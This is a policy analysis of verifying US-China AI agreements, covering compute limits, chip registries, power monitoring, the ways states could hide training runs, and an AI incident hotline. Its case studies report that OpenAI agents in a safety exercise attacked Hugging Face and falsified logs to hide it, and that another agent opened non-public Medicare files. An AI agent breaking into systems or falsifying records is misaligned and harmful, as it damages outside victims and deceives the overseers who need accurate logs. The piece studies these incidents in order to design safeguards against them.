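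Changes in the rules that officers follow would be some evidence that a promise is being kept. Congress could pass the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, which Frudd says is one of two bills Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June. China could then read the law and watch whether American courts and inspectors enforced it. China could publish an equivalent order to its own forces, though outsiders would find it harder to tell whether they obeyed.

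A pledge to keep humans in charge of strikes would be more convincing if an army visibly accepted a military disadvantage to honour it. Each side already watches the other's exercises closely. If drones repeatedly turned back or held their fire when jamming cut them off from their operators, the other side would see that the army was giving up speed to keep a human in charge. An army could stage this and change the software afterwards, so one exercise would not be enough. After a real incident, such as an attack on the wrong ship, a government could also name the officer who approved the strike and hand over the record of the order. If it could not identify who approved the strike, the pledge had probably failed.

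## How an AI agreement could be verified

Most research on verifying AI agreements concentrates on chips, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them running for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a small city. By contrast, an army can change a drone's software overnight without anyone outside noticing. Much of the research builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a system for detecting forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep records that let an inspector confirm how they had trained the model, and governments would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. The system would exclude consumer computers.

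### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Two cover what a developer has declared, testing whether it produced its models and their outputs as it claims and whether those models have the properties the agreement requires. The other two are meant to detect undeclared work, one in known data centres and the other in hidden ones. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check. For example, American inspectors could correctly certify every training run China declared and still miss one in a data centre they didn't know about.

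The table ranks four possible rules, starting with the one whose breach would be easiest to observe.

| Rule | What inspectors would check | How a breach could stay hidden | Would a breach show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on training compute | How many chips each developer has and what they have been doing | Small or scattered sites; heavy use of compute after training | Usually, for the largest runs |
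| Tests before release | That the developer ran the test honestly, and released the same model | Private use of an untested model | A public release would; private use would not |
| A ban on a dangerous use, such as designing a pathogen | What people ask models to do | A few people with a few chips and a downloaded model | Rarely, until somebody got hurt |
| Human control of weapons | Whether an officer approved each strike | The weapon looks the same either way | Hardly ever |

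Anyone could notice if a company released a model without a test certificate. But Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products miss secret models, such as one used only for cyberattacks, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and fake the results.

Rules on AI-enabled weapons are the hardest to verify because the evidence is in software that armies don't want to show their rivals. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that governments could verify such rules to a "very limited" extent today, and only to a "limited" extent after five years of serious effort. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests monitoring the compute that armed forces use to develop AI. That would help if the most dangerous military systems needed a lot of compute, but Baker and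 colleagues think small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. Monitoring compute also wouldn't show whether anyone had approved a strike.

The easiest rule to check may not be the one that makes people safest. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer to restrict dangerous systems directly, perhaps by requiring developers to prove their models safe. They used training compute as a proxy because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to say what such a proof should contain.

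### The size of a forbidden training run

Suppose two governments want to detect any training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the developer wants to finish in 90 days, each of which has 86,400 seconds. The number of chips needed is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 160,000

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 240 megawatts (MW). A developer willing to take a year could do the same work with about 40,000 chips and 60 MW, which is still a very large installation.

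If better methods let developers reach the same capability with a third of the compute a year later, a 90-day run would then need about 54,000 chips and 80 MW. After three years at that rate, it would need only about 6,000 chips and 9 MW. If efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, it would need about 20,000 chips and 30 MW after three years.

A fixed limit therefore becomes more permissive every year. If efficiency triples annually, governments that wanted to keep prohibiting the same capability would have to cut the limit from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to about 2 × 10²⁵ within three years. Each cut would cover more companies and universities, and every government with a promising company just below the old limit would have a reason to object. The two governments could agree on a schedule of cuts in advance, although nobody knows how fast efficiency will improve. They could also restrict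 the research that improves it, but inspectors would then be monitoring scientists as well as machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to verify such restrictions.

Experts disagree widely about where to set a limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals with a firm ceiling. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The run in the example would be legal under the highest ceiling but is 500 times the lowest.

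### Finding data centres from outside

Satellite monitoring is attractive because it doesn't require permission from the country being observed. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

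One analysis concluded that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. That threshold comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. The 240 MW site in the example would therefore be hard to miss, but the 9 MW site that could do the same job three years later might escape notice, even though intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier.

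Electricity use can also help reveal data centres. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that satellites can see the transmission lines that feed large sites, and suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. This works less well for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which inspectors could plausibly visit, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

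A government determined to hide a site could generate its own power, build underground or disguise the site as a factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that even a seabed site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s was technically feasible, though repairs would be extremely difficult. An ordinary industrial building would be a much easier disguise, since lorries and workers attract no attention there. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips are possible. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

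### Keeping track of chips

A registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre. It could reveal that chips were missing without anyone first having to find the building that held them. A registry is more realistic because a few companies control key parts of production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. China is trying to build up its own industry, so Beijing would also have to let the registry cover Chinese factories.

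Smugglers could divert chips in transit, and owners could file false records. A greater problem is that millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for six runs of the size in the example if one owner had them all, which is unlikely. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking just for large sites.

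Some of the work could start with existing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking whether a buyer's declared use of its chips fits its normal line of business, which is not invasive, and auditing how much capacity cloud companies give each customer, which is more invasive. Governments could test such methods on exports and later adapt them for an international agreement. China might reasonably object to a treaty system that began as a way to deny it chips.

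A group of more than two dozen researchers would go further and change the chips. Under their plan, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two members of the group, described this in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* as a pause of perhaps ten years. Older chips would gradually go out of service, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of the group. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few factories, though they would still have to watch the older chips until they were gone. Verification would be easier, but the agreement would be far more drastic, since governments would have to stop production of some of the most valuable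 goods in the world.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, compare them with the registry and examine the wiring. Nuclear and missile agreements have used similar inspections. Inspectors can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, but they can confirm that it is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the most reliable fallback when other checks leave doubts.

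A power meter would give more information without revealing the model. Most large-scale training cycles about once a second between heavy calculation, when chips draw a lot of power, and exchanging results, when they draw less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software designed to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. The software needs only two power readings a second, from a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

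Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding training. Only varying the amount of work in each cycle by extreme amounts worked well. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the irregular work also meant that the operator needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. If that held for the run in the example, the operator would need at least 300,000 chips. These results look promising, but the power data came from a mathematical model, and the software would also flag other kinds of work with a similar rhythm.

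To find out which model a site is training, inspectors would need devices that record data. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would copy the traffic between chips for later comparison with what the operator had declared. An operator might evade them with an unrecorded connection or with code disguised as something harmless. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden spying equipment in the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores ways to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust.

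Building the recorder into the chip could give the most complete information. Some advanced chips already have "confidential computing" features, which protect data during a calculation and can certify which program the chip ran. But American officials would have to trust Huawei's chips, and Chinese officials Nvidia's. Harack and colleagues warn that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer separate devices, partly because both countries could help make them with older and simpler manufacturing technology.

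### Recomputing parts of a training run

A developer that has declared a training run could also prove that it took place as described. If the developer has recorded the starting state and data for a short stretch of the run, an inspector can repeat those steps and should get the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. Inspectors can't check the whole run this way because it would be expensive and, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs from different random starting points produce different models.

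The inspector would choose the stretches at random after the developer had submitted its records. If the developer has falsified a fraction f of the run and the inspector repeats k stretches, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Repeating 60 stretches gives a 95% chance of detection if 5% of the run is falsified, but only 45% if 1% is falsified. In the second case, the inspector needs to repeat about 300 stretches to reach 95%.

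That could take a lot of computing power. If each sample were one ten-thousandth of the run in the example, 300 samples would keep about 5,000 chips busy for 90 days. Shorter samples would need less. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combined quick "fingerprints" of a model's behaviour with occasional repeats of this kind. They report that checking took little computing power and put little burden on the developer. They tested their method on language models of up to about 2 billion parameters, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion.

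Repeating samples of the declared work can expose a false record, but it can't find a run that the developer never declared. To look for one, inspectors would have to add up the compute used in all the declared work, compare it with what the site's chips could have done in the same period, and ask the developer to explain any large gap.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A large training project needs many engineers, and any of them might disclose a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple, and closer to ready than any of the new devices. People can also report things that a meter can't detect, such as an order to fake a test. A defector, for example, gave an inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

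Governments could evade these methods by using a small, loyal team and punishing anyone who talked. That is probably easier in China than in the United States, so the two countries would not gain equally from a whistleblower programme. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that problems like this make the programme's effectiveness unclear. A whistleblower might also reveal trade secrets unrelated to the agreement, unless the programme limited what people could report.

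Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other side's consent by recruiting agents, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. They can also check whether a rival's declarations are complete. But an agency often can't publish its evidence without exposing its source, so an American president might be certain that China had cheated and still be unable to convince others.

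### Scattered training and compute used after training

Developers prefer to put their chips in one place because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for a while and share compressed results over an ordinary internet connection. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that these methods make training harder to detect and to shut down.

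In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimated what it would cost to evade compute governance by splitting training across sites. In his simulation, each site had at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the sites communicated over a slow consumer-grade connection, and the developer had up to two years.

| Training compute | Sites needed | Cost of the hardware |
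|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ operations | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

Scattered training is also inefficient. Rahman estimated that the largest run would produce a model no better than a well-designed run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a single data centre. He extrapolated from published experiments and expects the methods to improve, but his results suggest that tiny sites threaten a low limit much more than a high one. An evader carrying out the run in the example would do better to use 25 sites of just under 10 MW each, which would lose less efficiency and might still escape satellites. A chip registry would guard against this better than satellites would. Rahman also recommends registering any cluster with a lot of memory, because a large model needs the memory even when each site does little of the calculation.

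Compute used after the main training run can also weaken a limit on training. Developers improve a finished model with further training, which Rahman notes is easier to spread across many sites. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban fine-tuning above 10²³ operations as well as ordinary training above 10²⁴. But the UK AI Security Institute found in its tests that a model can perform better without more training if its user gives it more time and computing power. A developer could stay below every training limit and then use its chips to run thousands of copies of the model for longer.

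A limit on training alone would miss other large uses of compute. Governments could extend the limit to cover them, but inspectors would then be monitoring the machines that handle customers' questions and government work, which is much more sensitive than monitoring a declared training run.

### What verification gives away

| Method | Secrets it could expose | Is it available now? |
|---|---|---|
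| Satellites and power lines | Little that rivals can't already see | Yes, for sites above about 10 MW |
| Chip registry | Where companies and armed forces keep their chips | Partly; the owners of most chips are known, but not the locations |
| Inspections | Equipment, layout and any military work nearby | The techniques are, but inspectors would need access |
| Power meters | How busy a site is, and when | The meters are; the detection software has worked only in simulations |
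| Network taps | Models, data and code, unless the device protects them | No; engineers still have to design and test suitable ones |
| Recorders on chips | The same | Some security features are; a complete system is not |
| Recomputing samples | Training data, code and parts of the model | On small models |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the person knows | Yes, with some legal and practical preparation |
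| Intelligence | Anything the agency finds, and its sources if it publishes the evidence | Yes |

The methods that reveal the most about a violation also reveal the most unrelated information. A rival that obtained a model's weights would get the benefit of a training run worth billions without paying for it. Even a registry of data centre addresses can be dangerous, because it would serve as a list of targets if the two countries were threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, as supporters of deterrence propose.

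Harack and colleagues suggest a way to check secret data without handing it to the other side. As a chip or network device runs, it calculates a short code from the data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but anyone later given the data can confirm that it matches. The developer then sends the data to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. A program that both sides have examined checks the data there and reports only whether the developer obeyed the rule.

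If it worked, this would remove much of the conflict between transparency and security. But the neutral data centre would hold some of the most valuable secrets in both countries, so the world's best hackers would try to break in. Each side would also have to be sure that the checking program did nothing else. A government might accept this arrangement for a company's models long before it did for an intelligence agency's.

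### How long it would take, and what it would cost

Harack and colleagues give the most hopeful estimates. They think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of concentrated work. It would take several years for new chips with built-in recorders to make up a useful share of all chips. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

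Baker and colleagues set no date. They found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but expect that operators could bypass the devices on or beside chips until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more sceptical, and concludes that international proposals depend on technology that does not yet meet the standard governments would need. These judgements are compatible, because a team could build a prototype in months but years could pass before two hostile governments trusted it in every large data centre.

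The field is also small, so the optimistic estimates are not independent. Miles Brundage helped write both the Baker and Harack reports, and Aaron Scher contributed to the Harack report and to his own institute's proposals. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on the technology as a small group. Harack and colleagues made their estimate in July 2025, so the five years would end in 2030 only if the serious effort had begun immediately.

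Published costs are much vaguer. Harack and colleagues list the cost of recording network traffic on a large scale among the unanswered questions. For scale, the 160,000 chips in the example would cost about $8 billion at the prices in Rahman's simulation, about $50,000 per H100 with servers and networking. If verification added 5%, that one site would need another $400 million, which is a lot for a research budget but modest for a company that can afford the site. Delays might bother the company more, because it could lose customers if a check held up each new model by a month.

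### Whether the checks must come first

According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, when US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. People who share his worry want working checks before any agreement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that such checks would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Amodo has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes verification technology, but the fear of being the only one to stop is real.

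Waiting for verification tools before negotiating is a problem because some of the checks can't exist without an agreement. Neither government can build a neutral data centre alone, or find out alone whether its inspectors can do their job in the other's laboratories. Harack and colleagues say that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable unless governments have the political will to install the equipment. If leaders refuse to negotiate until the tools are ready, and nobody pays for the tools until leaders negotiate, the talks won't start and the tools won't be built.

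Whether verification must come before an agreement could depend on how much a country would lose if its rival cheated. Two governments could exchange testing methods before they can verify much, but a rival that secretly ignored a limit on frontier training for a year might gain a decisive lead. Governments could first apply such a limit to the largest sites, which they can already see, and extend it to smaller ones as verification tools improve. Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

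If an agreement starts with what is visible, a government could move forbidden work to places it doesn't yet cover. This approach also wouldn't help verify the sudden halt that Jeremie Harris expects after a disaster, when Trump and Xi would have only the tools that already existed.

Some people would rather such tools did not exist. Baker and colleagues warn that a system able to monitor all large-scale computing could concentrate power or slow useful research. They would limit monitoring to computing that uses thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve before the system could be used to shut down a site.

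### Who could build each part

Safety institutes are the obvious place to develop the devices and then try to defeat them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the institutes could help fund research and run trials with companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would give the main job to one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, with Nvidia under contract and foreign partners where possible. Chinese officials would be suspicious of a device designed only by American engineers, however good it was, so Chinese engineers would need to take part early enough to change the design.

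Private experts could begin that cooperation by agreeing on a design, though they couldn't put it into practice themselves. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, compares ways of turning broad safety goals into claims that somebody could check. It also discusses how the two countries might develop tools that both trust. It concludes that practical arrangements would need more research and testing, and the involvement of governments and industry.

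A scientific panel could help governments keep the limit up to date by publishing a yearly estimate of how much compute a given capability requires. Negotiators would then know how outdated a fixed limit had become. The UN panel could do this within its mandate as long as it left the choice of a new limit to governments. Another UN body, the Scientific Advisory Board, has already published a brief on verifying how developers train and test frontier models, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

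Inspections would need a permanent organisation. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's methods might apply to AI. The United States and China might prefer to inspect each other directly, which would require fewer countries to agree but leave the others relying on what the two governments reported.

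Only leaders could decide which buildings inspectors may enter. Both armed forces would ask for exemptions, and some would be hard to refuse. But a government that could exempt any site by calling it military could easily hide a forbidden training run there. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later requests to inspect them would be easier to grant. Either government could start doing this without waiting for the other.

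## Whether an AI incident line would be used in time

An incident line needs no inspectors and reveals little until somebody uses it, so it is one of the easiest AI agreements to sign. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk" (2026) traces the idea to the 2023 Woodside summit, where Xi Jinping seemed to seriously want an emergency channel. But a warning helps only if it arrives before the other government has decided what happened and how to respond, and American and Chinese officials have often failed to reach each other that quickly.

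### What a working line needs

If engineers in California discovered that one of their AI agents had broken into a Chinese power company's computers, somebody would have to decide whether to report it, so the two governments would need an agreed threshold. Beijing would need someone on duty at all hours who understands technical messages and has the authority to reply before senior officials have met. Both sides would need a way to authenticate messages, especially if the agent might have got into ordinary email. They would also need to agree on what to do next. For example, the Americans might send the agent's network addresses within two hours, while the Chinese checked their own records before retaliating.

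| Requirement | What the two governments had said publicly by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The channel is for "incidents", which neither has defined |
| Person on duty | Nothing |
| Authority to speak | Nothing |
| Authentication | Nothing |
| Next step | Nothing beyond Scott Bessent's promise of a prompt warning |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out most of these gaps just before the Shenzhen summit, and early reports from Shenzhen did not resolve them. The governments may have settled some details privately, and they have good reason to keep authentication codes secret. They have less reason to hide the threshold, because AI companies would have to know it to report anything.

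Experts disagree about where the threshold for using the line should be. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, while Chan's would probably have covered neither.

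A low threshold for using the line could produce a lot of messages. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). The two governments could send minor cases as routine text and reserve an alarm for urgent ones. Routine messages would also give the people on duty some practice.

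Who should run the line depends on which danger it is for. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from CAISI, the American safety institute. China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, would run the Chinese end. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels may disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones.

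Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has instead proposed a military hotline, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* explains that either country could use it to tell the other whether an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings consider a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, which could leave a government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. A foreign ministry would struggle to reach military commanders that quickly, so the two countries may need both lines.

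Governments should staff the line with people who are likely to stay in the job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva talks ended after Joe Biden left office mainly because of how the American side had staffed them.

### The lines between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) recounts that the Soviet ambassador had sent his cables by telegraph runner and could only hope that the man would not stop on the way. The hotline carried text instead of speech, which gave each side time to read a message carefully before answering.

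On 5 June 1967, when the Six Day War began, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin used the hotline to contact President Lyndon Johnson. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told Kosygin over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was entering the war.

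An AI incident line would often have to carry a similar message, that something alarming is not an attack. Johnson could send his immediately because he knew why the aircraft were flying, but a president whose country's AI agents have escaped may know no more about what happened than the victim does.

Washington and Moscow used the hotline dozens of times during the Cold War, according to Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). Ruhl warns that its effect is hard to measure because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know what would have happened without the line.

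The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other and had sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep their distance, banned mock attacks and set out signals for announcing their intentions. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. By commonly cited American estimates, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year afterwards. Relations between the superpowers were improving at the same time, so the agreement probably doesn't explain the whole decline. But it shows the value of defining an incident precisely, because captains knew what to avoid and the other navy knew what it could complain about.

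In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, staffed day and night. The centres mostly send routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, and leave crises to the hotline. They exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone. A State Department official runs the American centre with a senior military officer as deputy, and Karson and Koh suggest copying this arrangement for AI, with a deputy from CAISI. An AI line could also begin with routine messages, such as a weekly list of minor incidents. The operators would then know each other's message formats, and perhaps each other's names, before a serious incident.

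### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Freeman and McFarland found that Beijing rarely uses such links in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Karson and Koh add that calls on the presidential hotline also went unanswered.

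When a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in early 2023, American diplomats got no answer to their first questions, according to RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication*. After the US Air Force shot the balloon down, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the defence line. Wei refused the call, and his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

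The defence line is also slow by design. According to China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, a caller has to give notice, get the other side's agreement and fix a time before talking, with a 48-hour window for responses. The Chinese defence minister may also be unable to decide anything during the call. In 2024, when that article appeared, he was not a member of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

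Chinese scholars describe much of the silence as deliberate. Wang Xue of Nanjing University wrote that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve" and to pressure the other side. Many Chinese strategists also think a reliable hotline would make American forces bolder, because pilots could fly closer to China's coast knowing that a phone call would smooth over a collision. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving seatbelts to speeding drivers. They add that Chinese strategists see a crisis partly as a chance to gain leverage, which a quick call could waste.

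Another explanation is that Chinese officials need permission before they talk to Americans, so nobody answers until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. Better procedures for an AI channel can help officials who lack permission, but not leaders who want to stay silent. Freeman and McFarland favour one of Ruhl's suggestions, a text line with a button that acknowledges a message without replying to it. A junior official could press it without committing China to anything.

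China has talked when it feared an attack. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese commanders worried that Donald Trump might start a conflict before the election, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used the defence line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. China Brief concludes that Beijing responds only when it sees a real risk of escalation. One success is weak evidence, but if this is right, Chinese officials would probably answer a message about an intrusion into a nuclear command network and might ignore one about a hospital website.

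The record is worse for incidents that start in China. The balloon incident is the closest precedent for an escaped Chinese AI agent, since the Americans noticed a Chinese object where it should not have been and Beijing was slow to explain it. If an American agent escaped, a text line would at least deliver Washington's explanation, even if nobody replied. But if American laboratories kept letting agents escape and Washington kept apologising, Beijing could regard the messages as another seatbelt for speeders, a safeguard that encourages recklessness.

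### If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a safety exercise. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the American government could not have warned Beijing during the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. If Beijing had asked on 16 July whether the attackers were American, Washington could honestly have said only that it would check with its AI companies. It could have sent its first useful message on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

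The delay would have left Chinese investigators several days to reach their own conclusion. They would have seen hundreds of coordinated attackers covering their tracks, which looks a lot like the work of an intelligence agency. By 20 July, a Chinese minister might have publicly accused the United States, and would then have found it awkward to accept that the attack was an accident.

Beijing would also have had to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government caught spying could falsely blame a runaway agent. OpenAI could have helped by supplying the times of the agents' actions and the addresses they used, which Chinese engineers could compare with the victim's records. A close match would show that the attack came from OpenAI's systems. It would not prove that nobody had ordered the attack, though a spy agency would be unlikely to share that much detail.

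### If the Medicare files had been Chinese

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It said the agent had been in an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that the company had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

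If the website had been Chinese, Washington could have warned Beijing in August at the earliest, and only if OpenAI had told American officials immediately. With the actual delay, the message would have come 84 days after the intrusion, when it would have been more an admission of what had happened than a timely warning.

Even a late message could have been useful if China had noticed the intrusion and blamed American spies. If China hadn't noticed, American officials would have had to decide whether to volunteer an embarrassing fact about a leading American company. Karson and Koh's definition would not have required them to disclose it, because their channel is for events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. Viewing some health statistics does not meet that definition.

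A line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia in either case, because Australia would not be on it. The global alert system that Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council would have included Australia.

A third case from 2026 did involve a Chinese target. In the spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the Americans discovered this only after their aircraft had taken off, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times about a CNN report. Nobody would have used an AI incident line before then, because nobody knew that AI had caused the problem. An ordinary military line might have helped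 if the Americans had been willing to ask Beijing about the cargo, but asking could have alerted the ship.

### Where the time went

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home. In the Medicare case, though, discovering the incident took longer than reporting it. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn what its agent had done, depending on when in August it found out, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents were involved.

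American reporting rules would have done little to shorten either delay. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, which neither incident did. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That provision might apply to the Hugging Face agents, but lawyers could dispute this for longer than 15 days.

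New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours. Under both laws, the report goes to a state government, which would still have to pass it to whoever runs the channel in Washington. Karson and Koh consider reporting systems in both countries underdeveloped.

China's rules are faster but mainly apply to victims. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. A Chinese victim of the Hugging Face attack might therefore have told its government several days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. It is less clear whether a Chinese developer would have to report its own agent for breaking into a foreign website.

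The victim's government may often be the first to know of an incident, so a line that carries only warnings from the agent's country of origin would be used too late. Either side should also be able to send a list of suspicious addresses and ask whether any of the other side's companies recognises them. OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. If the disclosure prompted OpenAI's search, a question sent on 13 July might have produced an answer by about 17 July.

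A reporting law can't make a company disclose what it hasn't noticed. Governments could require laboratories to keep records of every outside system their agents contact, and to search those records within hours when an official asks. This would probably have helped more in both cases than a shorter reporting deadline. In the Medicare case, someone would still have had to ask for the search, or the company would have had to check its records unprompted.

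The channel between governments matters most when time is short. Waiting 48 hours for a call would have added only two days to the 84 in the Medicare case, but the same wait would make the line useless if an AI agent got into a nuclear command network.

### How to tell whether the channel works

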